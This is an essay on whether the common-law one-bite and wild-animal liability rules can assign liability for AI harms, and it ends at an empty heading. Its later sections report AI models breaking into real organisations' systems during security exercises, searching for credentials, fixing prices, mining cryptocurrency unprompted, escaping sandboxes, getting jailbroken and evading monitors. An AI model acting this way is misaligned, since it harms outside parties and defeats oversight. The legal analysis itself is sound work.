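# The one-bite rule for animal keepers as an analogy for AI liability

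## Liability for wild and domestic animals at common law

The one-bite rule is the popular name for a common-law rule on liability for harm done by domestic animals. (Common law is the law that judges build up case by case, in England and in the countries that adopted its system.) The keeper of a dog, horse or cow is liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was, if the keeper knew or had reason to know that this particular animal was dangerous in a way that others of its kind are not. Lawyers call that knowledge *scienter*, from the Latin for "knowingly". The keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, is liable even without such knowledge. Despite the rule's name, a keeper can be liable for a domestic animal's first bite, because courts accept other kinds of warning that the animal is dangerous.

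Both rules depart from the usual basis of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. That basis is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A farmer who leaves a gate open and lets cattle on to a road may well be negligent. If a storm blows down a sound gate, the farmer probably is not, and a driver who hits a cow bears the loss. Strict liability applies even if the defendant took reasonable care, though the injured person must still prove that the defendant kept the animal and that it did the harm.

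American courts take much of their wording from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of US common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it but need not. The Second Restatement's animal sections date from 1977, and the Third Restatement, from 2010, keeps their substance in shorter form.

### Wild animals

Section 507 of the Second Restatement covers wild animals, which older books call *ferae naturae*. It makes the possessor liable for harm to another's person, land or belongings "although the possessor has exercised the utmost care to confine the animal" (quoted in Webb, *Exotic Pet Liability*). A further subsection limits this liability to harm from a danger that is characteristic of the class of animal or that the possessor knows or has reason to know about. The Third Restatement states the rule in §22. Lewis &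 Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces its definition of a wild animal as one belonging to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained.

English judges reached this position in stages. In *May v Burdett* (1846), a monkey bit a woman, and she and her husband sued its keeper, alleging that he knew the monkey was fierce but not that he had been careless in securing it. The court held that they did not have to allege carelessness, since the wrong lay in keeping such an animal with knowledge of its habits. Plaintiffs still had to show knowledge, but *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890) removed that requirement too, at least for some species. An elephant on show had injured the plaintiff, and the court held the exhibitors liable even though the jury found that they did not know it was dangerous. Putney explains in *Section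 42 Injuries By Wild Animals* that the law conclusively presumes notice from the general character of the species.

*Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957) applied that presumption to Bullu, a trained circus elephant. She was passing a booth in London when a small dog ran out and snapped at her. She chased the dog, the booth came down, and a performer inside was hurt. Mr Justice Devlin accepted that Bullu was in practice no more dangerous than a cow. He still held the circus strictly liable because elephants are dangerous as a class, and he gave no weight to her being frightened rather than savage. American courts take the same approach. In *Eyrich v. Earl*, a New Jersey court quoted Prosser and Keeton's standard textbook on wild species: "No member of such a species, however domesticated, can ever be regarded as safe."

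A keeper's liability therefore depends heavily on whether the animal counts as wild or domestic. According to Mulheron (2016), in *Liability for animals*, English courts have classed elephants, bears, zebras and monkeys as wild, and bees and camels as domestic. In the camel case, a visitor to the London zoo was feeding a camel apples when it crushed his hand. The court classed the camel as domestic, noting that people elsewhere in the world use camels as beasts of burden, and dismissed the claim because the zoo did not know of any vice in this particular camel.

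### Domestic animals

Under §506, a domestic animal is one whose class is by custom devoted to human service at the time and place in which it is kept. Section 509 sets the liability rule for such animals. In *Trager v. Thor* (1994), the Michigan Supreme Court quoted §509 in full and drew three elements from it: the defendant possesses the animal, the defendant has scienter of "dangerous propensities abnormal to its class", and the harm results from that propensity. If all three are met, the possessor is liable "although he has exercised the utmost care".

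*Trager* was decided on possession. Robert Thor was minding his son's house for an afternoon. He shut the family sheepdog in a bedroom and went outside, a neighbour's child came in, and the dog bit her. Thor knew that the dog had bitten a child before. The court still refused to treat him as a keeper, a word it reserved for someone with enough custody and control to judge whether the animal is a risk and to decide whether it should stay in the community. A babysitter does not make that decision. A keeper need not own the animal, however. The court cited a 1927 New Hampshire case in which a house-sitter who looked after three dogs while their owner was abroad counted as their keeper. The court let the negligence claim against Thor go ahead.

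Because a keeper with scienter is liable despite using the utmost care, a stronger lead or a higher fence is no defence. The victim's inattention does not defeat the claim under §515 of the Second Restatement either, although §25 of the Third would reduce the damages in proportion to the victim's share of responsibility.

The phrase "abnormal to its class" excludes dangers that are normal for the class, even serious ones. In the Washington Court of Appeals' *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), an 82-year-old farmer entered a pasture where a friend kept a ram. The ram had always been friendly, but it knocked him down and kept butting him, by his account for as long as half an hour, until a neighbour drove it off. He spent 16 days in hospital. He would not accuse his friend of carelessness, so he argued that the owner of any ram should be strictly liable because rams are known to be dangerous. He lost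 because butting people is normal behaviour for a ram. The Restatement's commentary acknowledges that bulls, stallions and rams are more dangerous than cows, mares and ewes, but treats the danger as a customary part of farming and as inseparable from the temper that makes the males useful for breeding.

Bees are outside strict liability on similar grounds, because stinging is normal for bees. In *Earl v. Van Alstine* (1850), the plaintiff argued that bees are wild by nature, so their keeper must pay "at all events", but the New York Supreme Court rejected the argument. People who keep bees or bulls remain liable for negligence, and the care they owe rises with the danger. Under the comments to §518, the companion section on negligence, the keeper of a bull must take greater precautions than the keeper of a cow, and cannot plead ignorance of how bulls normally behave.

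### What counts as knowledge

Section 509 applies to a possessor who "knows or has reason to know" of the propensity. Under §12, which Dog Bite Law's *Restatement of Torts* reproduces, a person has reason to know a fact when he has information from which someone of reasonable intelligence would infer it or would act as though it were true. If he is more intelligent than that, he is judged by his own intelligence. "Should know" is a stricter standard because it also charges him with knowing whatever a reasonable person would have found out in performing a duty owed to someone else.

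Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that his dog snapped at her son. He now has reason to know that the dog is dangerous, even if he prefers not to believe her. If he had instead taken the dog from a shelter without asking why its last owner gave it up, and had heard no complaints, he would have no information suggesting danger and so no reason to know of it. Whether he *should* have known depends on whether he had a duty to ask.

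The Supreme Judicial Court of Maine insisted on this difference in *Howard v. Proctor* (1985). It adopted §509, pointed out that "reason to know" implies no duty to know, and added that Maine had never imposed strict liability on an owner merely because she should have known. Other courts are less strict about the distinction. The Michigan court in *Trager* quoted "reason to know" and a few lines later wrote "should have been known". New York's highest court cites §509 for a rule that covers any owner who "knows or should have known". Old English law was narrower than all of these and required actual knowledge, though Mulheron notes that this knowledge could be second-hand, as when a nine-year-old girl's knowledge was enough to make her father liable.

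The looser "should have known" wording can change the result. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), a dog slipped past its owner at the front door and bit a postal carrier in the shoulder. The owners said they had never seen it growl. Two other postal workers swore that it had repeatedly snarled, bitten at the window and slammed itself against the glass during deliveries, and that anyone at home must have noticed. The lower courts dismissed the claim, the trial court because nothing showed that the owners were at home during those deliveries. The Court of Appeals sent the case to trial on whether the owners should have known. If they were in the next room, they had the information and would be liable under either standard, but if they were always out at work, they would be liable only if they had a duty to find out.

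An owner can be on notice that a dog is dangerous even if it has never bitten anyone. The leading New York authority is the Court of Appeals' decision in *Collier v Zambito* (2004), where a family's mixed-breed dog, Cecil, bit a twelve-year-old guest in the face after the mother had invited the boy to let the dog smell him. The majority accepted that growling, snapping or baring the teeth can put an owner on notice, as can keeping the animal as a guard dog. How the owner restrains the dog may also be relevant. Even behaviour that is not ferocious counts if it reflects a tendency to put others at risk and that tendency causes the injury. The judges expressly denied that owners get an automatic "one free bite".

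The boy still lost. The family shut Cecil in the kitchen because he had barked at visitors, but "barking and running around are what dogs do", and there was no evidence that the family feared he would hurt anyone. Two judges dissented. They thought a jury could infer from the kitchen gate that the owners knew of a danger, and that a dog kept away from visitors has had no chance to bite one. The dissent has force, since on the majority's view an owner who prevents every incident also prevents most of the evidence. But if confinement alone proved knowledge, careful owners would create evidence against themselves whenever they confined their dogs.

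### One dog, two accidents

Suppose a keeper has several times seen his dog lunge at passing cyclists, although it has never reached anyone. One day it snaps a sound lead and brings a cyclist down. The keeper possesses the dog and knew of the lunging, which caused the injury. His best argument is that the habit is normal for dogs, because they chase things that move. A court that followed *Collier* would probably answer that repeated lunging at cyclists puts them at risk, whatever the dog's mood. The keeper would then be liable even though the lead was sound.

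A week later the same dog, playing in the garden, knocks over a child, who breaks an arm. The keeper knows the dog is dangerous because it lunges at cyclists, but the child's injury came from play. Section 509(2) limits strict liability to harm from the known propensity, so the child has to prove negligence, which can be hard. In *Whippey v Jones*, an English case that Mulheron describes, a Great Dane weighing twelve and a half stone bounded into a runner, who fell and badly broke his ankle. The court held that the owner was not negligent because the dog had never done anything like it before. In the New York case *Debellas v Verrill*, two dogs running together in an off-leash area on Long Island collided with a woman, and her claim also failed.

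The outcome of such a case can depend on how the dog's propensity is described. If the dog "lunges at cyclists", a jogger it attacks will have some difficulty recovering damages. If the same dog is described as one that "rushes at people who move fast", the jogger recovers, and perhaps a running child does too. The Restatement has no formula for choosing between the two descriptions.

If the dog were instead a hand-reared wolf that had never troubled anybody, the keeper would be liable to the cyclist even without an earlier lunge. He would probably be liable to the child as well. He could argue under §507 that playfulness is not the danger wolves are known for, but after *Behrens* an English court at least would have considered it irrelevant that the animal meant no harm.

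### Statutes, and a court that changed its mind

Many American legislatures have dropped the knowledge requirement for dog bites. The Vermont Supreme Court's *Martin v. Christman* (2014) refers to about eighteen states with strict liability for bites, nearly all of them by statute, including California, Arizona and Massachusetts. Washington's statute makes the owner liable if the dog bites someone who is in a public place or lawfully in a private one. The child with the broken arm cannot recover under a statute that covers only bites. Vermont courts have long required negligence even when the owner knew that the dog was fierce, and they treat that knowledge as the reason leaving it loose was careless. The court in *Martin* declined to change this rule for a three-year-old whom a boxer dog had bitten in the face without warning, and left the question to the legislature.

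England replaced the common-law rules with the Animals Act 1971. Section 2(1) makes the keeper of an animal of a "dangerous species" liable for any damage it causes. Such a species is one that people do not commonly domesticate in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or likely to do severe damage if they do any. (The zoo camel would have a harder time under that test.) For every other species, section 2(2) sets three requirements:

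- the damage is of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if it did;
- that likelihood was due to characteristics not normally found in the species, or not normally found "except at particular times or in particular circumstances";
- the keeper knew of those characteristics.

The issue in the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) was the exception inside the middle requirement. Something frightened three horses at night in Devon. They broke through an electric fence and a wooden one and ran to a main road about a mile away, where one of them hit Mr Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found the fencing adequate, and nobody suggested that the horses were unusual, since horses bolt when badly frightened. Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reported that the keepers lost by three votes to two.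 The majority held that bolting met the requirement because horses do not normally bolt except in particular circumstances. Lord Nicholls explained in *Mirvahedy v Henley and another* that a cow that stumbles and crushes someone is different, because cows are heavy in all circumstances.

English law therefore differs greatly from §509. An American court applying §509 would treat a bolting horse as normal for its class and consider only whether the keeper had fenced it in properly. Critics thought the Lords had gone too far. In 2008, an MP introduced a bill to restore the balance he believed Parliament had intended (Hansard, 2008). Neither that bill nor a government consultation in 2009 led to any change in the Act.

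New York law has moved towards more liability. In *Bard v Jahnke* (2006), a carpenter was mending stalls in a dairy barn when he was charged by a breeding bull that nobody had told him about. The Court of Appeals held that owners of domestic animals could be liable only under the scienter rule, not in negligence. That made New York an outlier, since some 36 states recognised negligence as an alternative, and exceptions soon followed for straying farm animals and then for veterinary clinics. In *Flanders*, the Court of Appeals overruled *Bard*'s bar on negligence claims without dissent, so an injured person may now claim under the scienter rule, in negligence, or both. The court reasoned in part that when liability depends on knowledge alone, owners have "little reason to familiarize themselves" with what their animals might do. The scienter rule survived, and a New York appellate court applied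 it in *Miller v Wamp* later in the same year as *Flanders*.

### Why the law treats the two classes differently

The Restatement justifies strict liability for wild animals by the unusual risk they pose. A person who keeps a leopard brings into the neighbourhood a danger that does not belong there. Dogs and cats are common, and the commentary to the Third Restatement, which the Vermont Supreme Court quoted, adds that their limited risks are largely reciprocal, since pet owners expose one another to them. A leopard keeper's neighbours do not impose a comparable risk in return.

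Judges have also been reluctant to make useful animals expensive to keep, since livestock feed people and pets keep them company. Fair notice is a separate concern. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *The Common Law* that a defendant should have had at least a fair chance of avoiding the harm before he has to answer for it. A dog's keeper gets that chance once the dog shows that it is dangerous, while a tiger's keeper has it from the day he acquires the animal. The Michigan Supreme Court reasoned that a keeper who knows of the danger and keeps the animal anyway has chosen to expose the people around him to it, and should bear the cost.

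These reasons do not always support the same result. Everyone knows that bulls are dangerous and can kill, so only usefulness and long custom can justify the exemption for them. Bullu the elephant was no great risk, but her keepers were strictly liable solely because of her species. Ireland's Law Reform Commission, in a 1977 paper that Mulheron cites, doubted that anyone could say whether the courts' criterion was that the animal was untamed, foreign or dangerous. A circus zebra may be foreign without being untamed or dangerous, and a native dog may be both untamed and dangerous.

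According to the Third Restatement, courts have been content to treat all dogs and all livestock as safe enough, but they might in future single out breeds or sexes that are unusually dangerous for their species and hold the owners strictly liable without proof that the individual animal had given any warning. The farmer in *Rhodes* asked the Washington Court of Appeals to do this for rams. The court refused because people who raise rams know they can be dangerous, and anyone else injured by a ram can still sue a careless owner in negligence.

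## AI systems as animals: which class they fall in and who keeps them

Lawyers who compare AI systems to animals usually start from three similarities. Dogs and AI systems both do things that nobody told them to do. Suing either is pointless, since neither has money or legal standing. And each has a person who chose to have it, controls it to some degree and benefits from it. The common law has long held that person liable for harm an animal does, in some cases without proof of carelessness, and these lawyers argue that it should do the same for AI systems.

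Keating, in *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins*, argues that self-driving cars lack the basic powers of a moral agent, so responsibility can only pass through them to someone else. He borrows from a separate rule for straying livestock, under which a farmer pays for the damage his cattle do on a neighbour's land whether or not he knew they were likely to wander. Most other writers have borrowed the rules for wild and domestic animals, so they have to decide which kind of animal an AI system is.

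Benefit matters least of the three similarities. Most dog owners earn nothing from their dogs, and the Michigan court in *Trager* defined a keeper by custody and control. The analogy therefore depends on whether anyone controls an AI system the way a keeper controls a dog.

Treating AI systems as wild animals is attractive partly because it spares the injured person a difficult proof. Someone injured by a tiger does not have to show that anything was wrong with it. Under product liability, the obvious alternative, the claimant has to show a defect in manufacture, design or warnings, as *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) explains. To prove a defective design, the claimant must point to a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk, which is hard when even the people who built a system cannot trace how it reached a decision.

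### From robots to frontier models

*Robots as Animals* (Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu, 2009) is an early version of the analogy and proposes a framework for liability when robots injure people. A year later, Kelley and colleagues revised the framework to distinguish mainly between dangerous robots and safe ones. Drawing on dangerous-dog laws, they suggested that bans or restrictions might suit the dangerous ones. This is closer to regulation than to liability, since a breed ban applies before any dog of that breed has hurt anyone. It also requires officials to list the dangerous types in advance, which is easier for a robot built for one job than for a model that people use for thousands of jobs.

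Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, suggested that courts might use the common-law classes of wild and domestic animals, treating especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, as wild, and innocuous systems or those with a proven safety record as domestic. Animals were one of five possible models he offered, along with corporations, employees, children and prisoners.

Scherer returned to the subject in a law review article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Pearson's *Whodunit?*, the article draws three principles from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. A principal (the person for whom the agent acts) is liable for wrongs that the agent commits with the principal's authority, for the principal's own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent, and for the agent's failure to carry out a duty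 to protect others, if the principal delegated that duty to the agent.

Lior also prefers agency law, in particular the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. But Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, points out that an agent who defies instructions and pursues a venture of his own is no longer an agent in the usual legal sense. His example is HAL, the computer that turns murderous in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A keeper cannot use an animal's disobedience as a defence, because dogs that bite people are seldom acting on instructions. This is an advantage of applying the animal rules to AI, since people worry most about systems that stop following instructions.

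In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil applies the wild-animal rule to the companies that build the most capable models. He likens developing them to keeping a pet tiger or blasting with dynamite, both of which carry strict liability under US law. He objects that in negligence cases courts examine only a small part of what a defendant did. If a driver hits someone, the court considers whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably check whether a developer had run the usual tests, but not question the decision to train a powerful system that nobody fully understands. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the consequences of that decision too.

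In one of Weil's examples, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, takes all the standard precautions, but someone jailbreaks the model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability in negligence, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The animal rule in Section 507 wouldn't cover the victims' losses either, because it applies to injury and property damage, not to money lost in a scam.

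Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part, some of whom suffer terrible side effects. Under his proposal, the company responsible would pay for their injuries and for the risk of a much larger disaster that no insurer could cover. He admits that this works only if near misses are common. With 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten they would probably not deter developers from the most extreme risks. Animal law has no equivalent, so a keeper whose tiger scratches a child does not pay for the people it might have killed.

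In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) discusses AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and focuses on those that hire people online to do physical tasks. For agents that escape control, he suggests adapting England's Animals Act 1971. The user would be treated as the keeper, strictly liable for losing control of an agent the user knew to be of a "dangerous species". Krook's candidates for that category include agents with known criminal features, agents without safeguards, and open-source models that nobody has tested by attacking them.

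Krook conflates two separate rules in the Act. He says it requires both a dangerous species and a keeper who knows of the danger, but the keeper's knowledge matters only for species not classed as dangerous. His example is a dog with a history of attacking people near a farm, but dogs are not a dangerous species under the Act because they are commonly domesticated in Britain.

The mistake affects whether a user is liable. Krook concedes that a user may have no warning if an agent goes wrong only at random, and would then escape liability. Parliament could close that gap by classing agents as a dangerous species. If it classed them with dogs instead, the gap would remain, and the claimant would also have to meet the other requirements of section 2(2).

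### Tiger or dog?

The legal tests conflict for a general-purpose model, which people use for anything from recipes to running a company's software. Such a model easily passes the §506 test of customary service to people. Lior observes that people program every AI system and train it for some task, which is domestication in a technological sense. But people have kept cows for centuries and learned how they behave, whereas developers release new models every few months, often with abilities that the previous ones lacked.

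Under the Third Restatement and the Animals Act, an animal's class depends partly on what it is likely to do unless someone restrains it. It is unclear what counts as restraint for an AI model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. If that training is like a fence, a court should assess the model without it, and a capable model without safeguards may well resemble a tiger. If the training is more like breeding, it has become part of the model's temperament, and the court should assess the model with it. The ease of jailbreaking supports the comparison to a fence, since a well-bred dog would not attack whenever a stranger said the right words. Krook cites tests in which the research group FAR.AI got past the safeguards of leading models by writing the opening of the model's answer for it.

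If models are classed with dogs, section 509 would not cover a fault that every model shares, because it applies only to dangers that are abnormal for the class. If anyone with enough patience can jailbreak any model on the market, that weakness is normal for models, and a developer who knew about it would be no more strictly liable than the ram's owner in *Rhodes*. Each company could defend itself by showing that its competitors' models had the same fault. English law would be less forgiving. After *Mirvahedy*, a claimant could argue that models, like horses, behave dangerously only in particular circumstances, and that the keeper knew what those were.

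Lior thinks that sorting AI systems into wild and domestic is arbitrary, because nobody can see how they make decisions. She adds that the choice hardly matters, since both rules lead to strict liability. Her first point is fair, but her second overlooks harm that comes without warning. A tiger's keeper is liable for that harm, while a dog's keeper is liable only if he was careless. Pearson, by contrast, overstates the difference between the rules when he describes the domestic rule as allowing an owner one dangerous incident. Courts accept growls and lunges as notice that an animal is dangerous, so a developer that had already seen comparable warning signs in its system would be strictly liable even for the first disaster.

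Scherer suggests that a system with a proven safety record might count as domestic. This is a bigger departure from animal law than it looks, since no amount of good behaviour would have made Bullu the circus elephant a domestic animal. The suggestion may still suit software better than the old rule, because a model's record covers every copy of it and not just one individual, as an elephant's does. But a record covers only the conditions that have come up so far. Smith and Neznamov (2019), in *It's Not the Robot's Fault!*, imagine a manufacturer that simulates billions of kilometres of driving and still misses the particular sunlight that makes its car swerve into a truck. Each new version of a model would also need a new record.

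The reasons for separating wild from domestic animals are a better guide to classifying AI than the definitions are. Like leopard keepers, the few companies that train frontier models endanger people who pose no similar risk in return. Using a chatbot is an ordinary activity, more like owning a dog. The law could follow these reasons by treating the developer of a new frontier model like a leopard keeper until the model has a long record, and the businesses that use it like dog owners. Developers could answer that judges exempted bulls from strict liability because farms need them, and that the world needs AI more. But farmers had kept bulls for a very long time before any judge considered the matter, so bulls had the long record that a new model lacks.

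### Who keeps a model?

Suppose a developer trains a model and runs it on its own servers. A property company uses the model to build an agent that manages the heating in a block of flats, and a caretaker tells the agent to cut the gas bill. On a freezing night the agent turns off the boiler and silences the low-temperature alarm. A pipe bursts, and water ruins the stock of the shop below. Nobody was careless. If the agent is treated like an animal, the shopkeeper needs to know who its keeper was.

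The caretaker does not have the custody and control that *Trager* required of a keeper. He can give the agent instructions, but he did not choose it and cannot know how it behaves elsewhere, so he is closer to the man who minded his son's sheepdog for an afternoon. Krook would still treat him as the keeper, while Pearson would protect end users even from negligence claims because they cannot be expected to understand the technology. Pearson's example is an elderly blogger who unknowingly posts a slander that an AI system invented. Pearson is right that strict liability would be harsh on such people, but ordinary negligence already protects a user who behaves sensibly, and a caretaker who heard the alarm and ignored it should be liable.

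The property company fits the role of keeper much better, since it chose the agent, connected it to the boiler, gave it control over the alarm and can disconnect it. The developer also has a good claim to be a keeper, because it tested the model and can retrain it or withdraw it from every customer at once. An animal can have two keepers, since section 6(3) of the Animals Act gives that status both to its owner and to anyone who has it in his possession.

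Smith and Neznamov reach a similar division without relying on animals, although they list the wild-animal rule as one way for a court to make a blameless user pay. They sketch a framework in which commercial developers and deployers are liable whenever a system performs unreasonably, while individual users are liable only for their own carelessness or worse. The developer or deployer of a delivery robot would pay if the robot misread its sensors and hurt a cyclist in a crash, but a customer who had hidden fireworks in the parcel would pay if they exploded on impact. In the burst-pipe example, the shopkeeper could then claim from the property company and the developer but not from the caretaker.

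It is also unclear where one "animal" ends and another begins. Smith and Neznamov note that an automated car could count as one system, as a thousand smaller ones, or as a tiny part of a network that includes all its manufacturer's connected cars. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper, describes a similar problem: control of AI agents is split among developers, hosts and providers. In the heating case, the model had a tendency to silence alarms, and the property company gave it the power to silence this one. It seems natural to call the developer the keeper of the model and the company the keeper of the agent.

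If the dog rule applies, who counts as a keeper can decide the case, because each keeper is liable only for dangers that it knew or had reason to know about. Suppose the developer had watched the model silence alarms in testing and told nobody. The developer would be strictly liable as a keeper, but the company would not. If the caretaker were the only keeper, nobody would be strictly liable.

Now suppose the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. The property company downloads them and runs the agent on its own machines. The developer can no longer observe the model, correct it or take it back. Under the *Trager* test, the company is now the only keeper, and the developer is like a breeder who has sold a dog. Under section 6(3), someone who gives up an animal remains its keeper only until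 another person takes it on, which happens within minutes for a popular model.

This result is strange, since a developer could end its liability as a keeper by giving its most dangerous model to everybody. The comparison with a breeder also favors the developer too much. A breeder gives up the dog and has usually met the buyer, while a developer who publishes weights keeps its own copy and supplies any number of strangers, some of whom will remove the safeguards. Weil thinks it plausible that a developer could be liable for harm done with its open model, even after someone has modified it. That liability would have to rest on the decision to release the model, as with blasting, because the developer no longer keeps the released copies. Weil does not think it would extend to a developer whose release merely helps rivals catch up and so pushes other companies to rush out products. He suggests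 that Meta's release of its Llama 3.1 model may have had that effect.

Open weights can also leave a victim with no keeper to sue. Krook points out that people can run an open model without an account, so it may be impossible to identify the user behind an agent. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that property law can give untraceable abandoned property to a new owner, but that AI systems able to copy and govern themselves complicate this. The rule works for things that people want, and nobody is likely to claim an agent that has just caused damage.

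### Animals are born and models are made

Lior's more basic objection is that people create AI systems to serve human purposes, while animals come into the world without human help and have lives of their own. A dog surprises its keeper because its needs and desires differ from his, but an AI system behaves surprisingly because of how people built it. On this view, the analogy is too generous to developers because it treats the results of their design choices, such as a model making things up, as if they were facts of nature like a dog's barking.

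But people shape animals too. Breeders select dogs for temperament, and trainers teach them to hunt, guard or attack. The law takes some account of this, since under *Collier* keeping a dog as a guard can help show that the owner knew it was dangerous. Training a model also resembles breeding more than the word "design" suggests. Developers choose the data and reward the results they want, but they do not write the behaviour line by line. Krook describes an agent that began mining cryptocurrency while researchers at Alibaba were training it, although nobody had asked it to and the task did not require it.

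This reply works better for deployers than for developers. The property company is in a position very close to that of someone who buys a grown dog, because it put a finished system to work among other people without having shaped its behaviour or being able to inspect it. The developer had far more influence over the model than any breeder has over a puppy, and could test it thousands of times before releasing it. Product liability suits that role, and Lior herself would let a claimant who can prove a defect rely on it alongside another claim. But it need not replace the keeper's liability while the developer still runs the model on its own servers. Likewise, a breeder who hires out a dangerous dog cannot avoid liability as its keeper by pointing out that he also bred it.

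## What counts as knowing that a model is dangerous

No court appears to have decided an AI case under §509 or any other form of the scienter rule, so applying the rule to AI developers means reasoning by analogy. The injured person would have to prove that the developer kept the model, that it knew or had reason to know of a dangerous tendency abnormal for models of that class, and that this tendency caused the harm. Keeping is easy to establish when a developer tests an unreleased model on its own servers. Knowledge is a harder question, partly because a company can learn about its models in many more ways than an owner can learn about a dog.

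### Where notice can come from

Developers often learn about dangerous tendencies from their own tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a test called Siren on new models before releasing them. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test. The model gets a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks it can reach. The testers deliberately weaken the sandbox and place something outside it that would help the model finish the task.

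Animal shelters do something similar when they push a fake hand towards a dog's food bowl. If the dog bites it, the shelter has reason to know that the dog may bite a real hand. A developer could object that the testers provoked the model, and this has some weight if nothing similar would happen in ordinary use. But real sandboxes also have unexpected holes, which is partly why Anthropic built the test.

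Complaints from users can also put a developer on notice, once somebody at the company has read them. An employee's warning should count as well, given that an English father was once held liable because of what his nine-year-old daughter knew. Much depends on how specific the warning is. An engineer who reports that a model has switched off its own monitoring has identified a tendency of that model, while a warning that AI may escape human control is closer to saying that dogs bite. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. Under §509, a court would need to know whether those warnings were about a particular model or about AI in general.

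A developer may also publish what it knows about a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that expected harm is low from "known misalignment" (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended). Anthropic could hardly deny later that it knew about those tendencies, though it could still argue that they were not dangerous.

Two state laws add to this record. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports. A dated report is good evidence of what a company knew and when. The record will still have gaps, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident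 only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer whose model broke into a company's computers and hurt nobody might not have to report it.

### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. Each model was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the internet open. In the case that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The models were running without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on released versions.

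The earliest incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and it is hard to show that Anthropic had reason to expect it. Anthropic acknowledges that it had seen milder forms of the same behaviour and described them in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. But its two examples come from later models, so neither could have served as a warning in January. Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business test. The Mythos Preview finding was probably available by the time Mythos 5 ran its exercise, and it was relevant because searching for credentials is a step towards a break-in.

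Anthropic would answer that its pre-release audits had given no sign of anything so serious. It had never tried a security exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Under "reason to know", that gap helps the developer, because it had no duty to investigate. A court that used "should have known" would have to consider whether a reasonable developer would have tried such an exercise.

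Anthropic had a transcript of the January break-in from the start, but nobody noticed it until August, a problem that dog owners rarely face. After OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Its automated search missed another set of transcripts that included the January one. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, far too many for a team of people to read, and a first filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer look.

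Suppose an owner's security camera has filmed his dog throwing itself at the window whenever the post arrives, but he has never watched the footage. It is doubtful that having the recording counts as having the information. The Maine court in *Howard* would probably side with him, since it recognised no duty to find out. He might lose in New York, where owners can be liable for what they should have known. His position gets worse if a neighbour's similar dog bites the postman, because he then has a reason to check the footage. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a similar reason to check, and Anthropic did.

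If monitoring software flags a dangerous run and no employee opens the alert, a court would have to decide whether the company knew of the danger. Software can also miss what a person might have seen. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would not have caught the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation.

By the end of July Anthropic clearly had notice. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

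This change of diagnosis matters less for liability than for research. A model that mistakes a real company for a simulated one is dangerous even without any intent to harm, and *Collier* does not require ferocity. Section 12 holds a person of superior intelligence responsible for what he himself could infer, so Anthropic could not rely on how the transcripts would look to a layman. It can infer more than a layman because it can rerun its models from any point in a transcript and examine their internal activity.

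Anthropic received further notice from a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. If Mythos 5 had then broken into another company during one of Anthropic's own tests, running the test carefully would not have been a defence under §509. The other company would still have had to show that the behaviour was abnormal for such models and that it had suffered property damage, not just financial loss.

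### One version and the next

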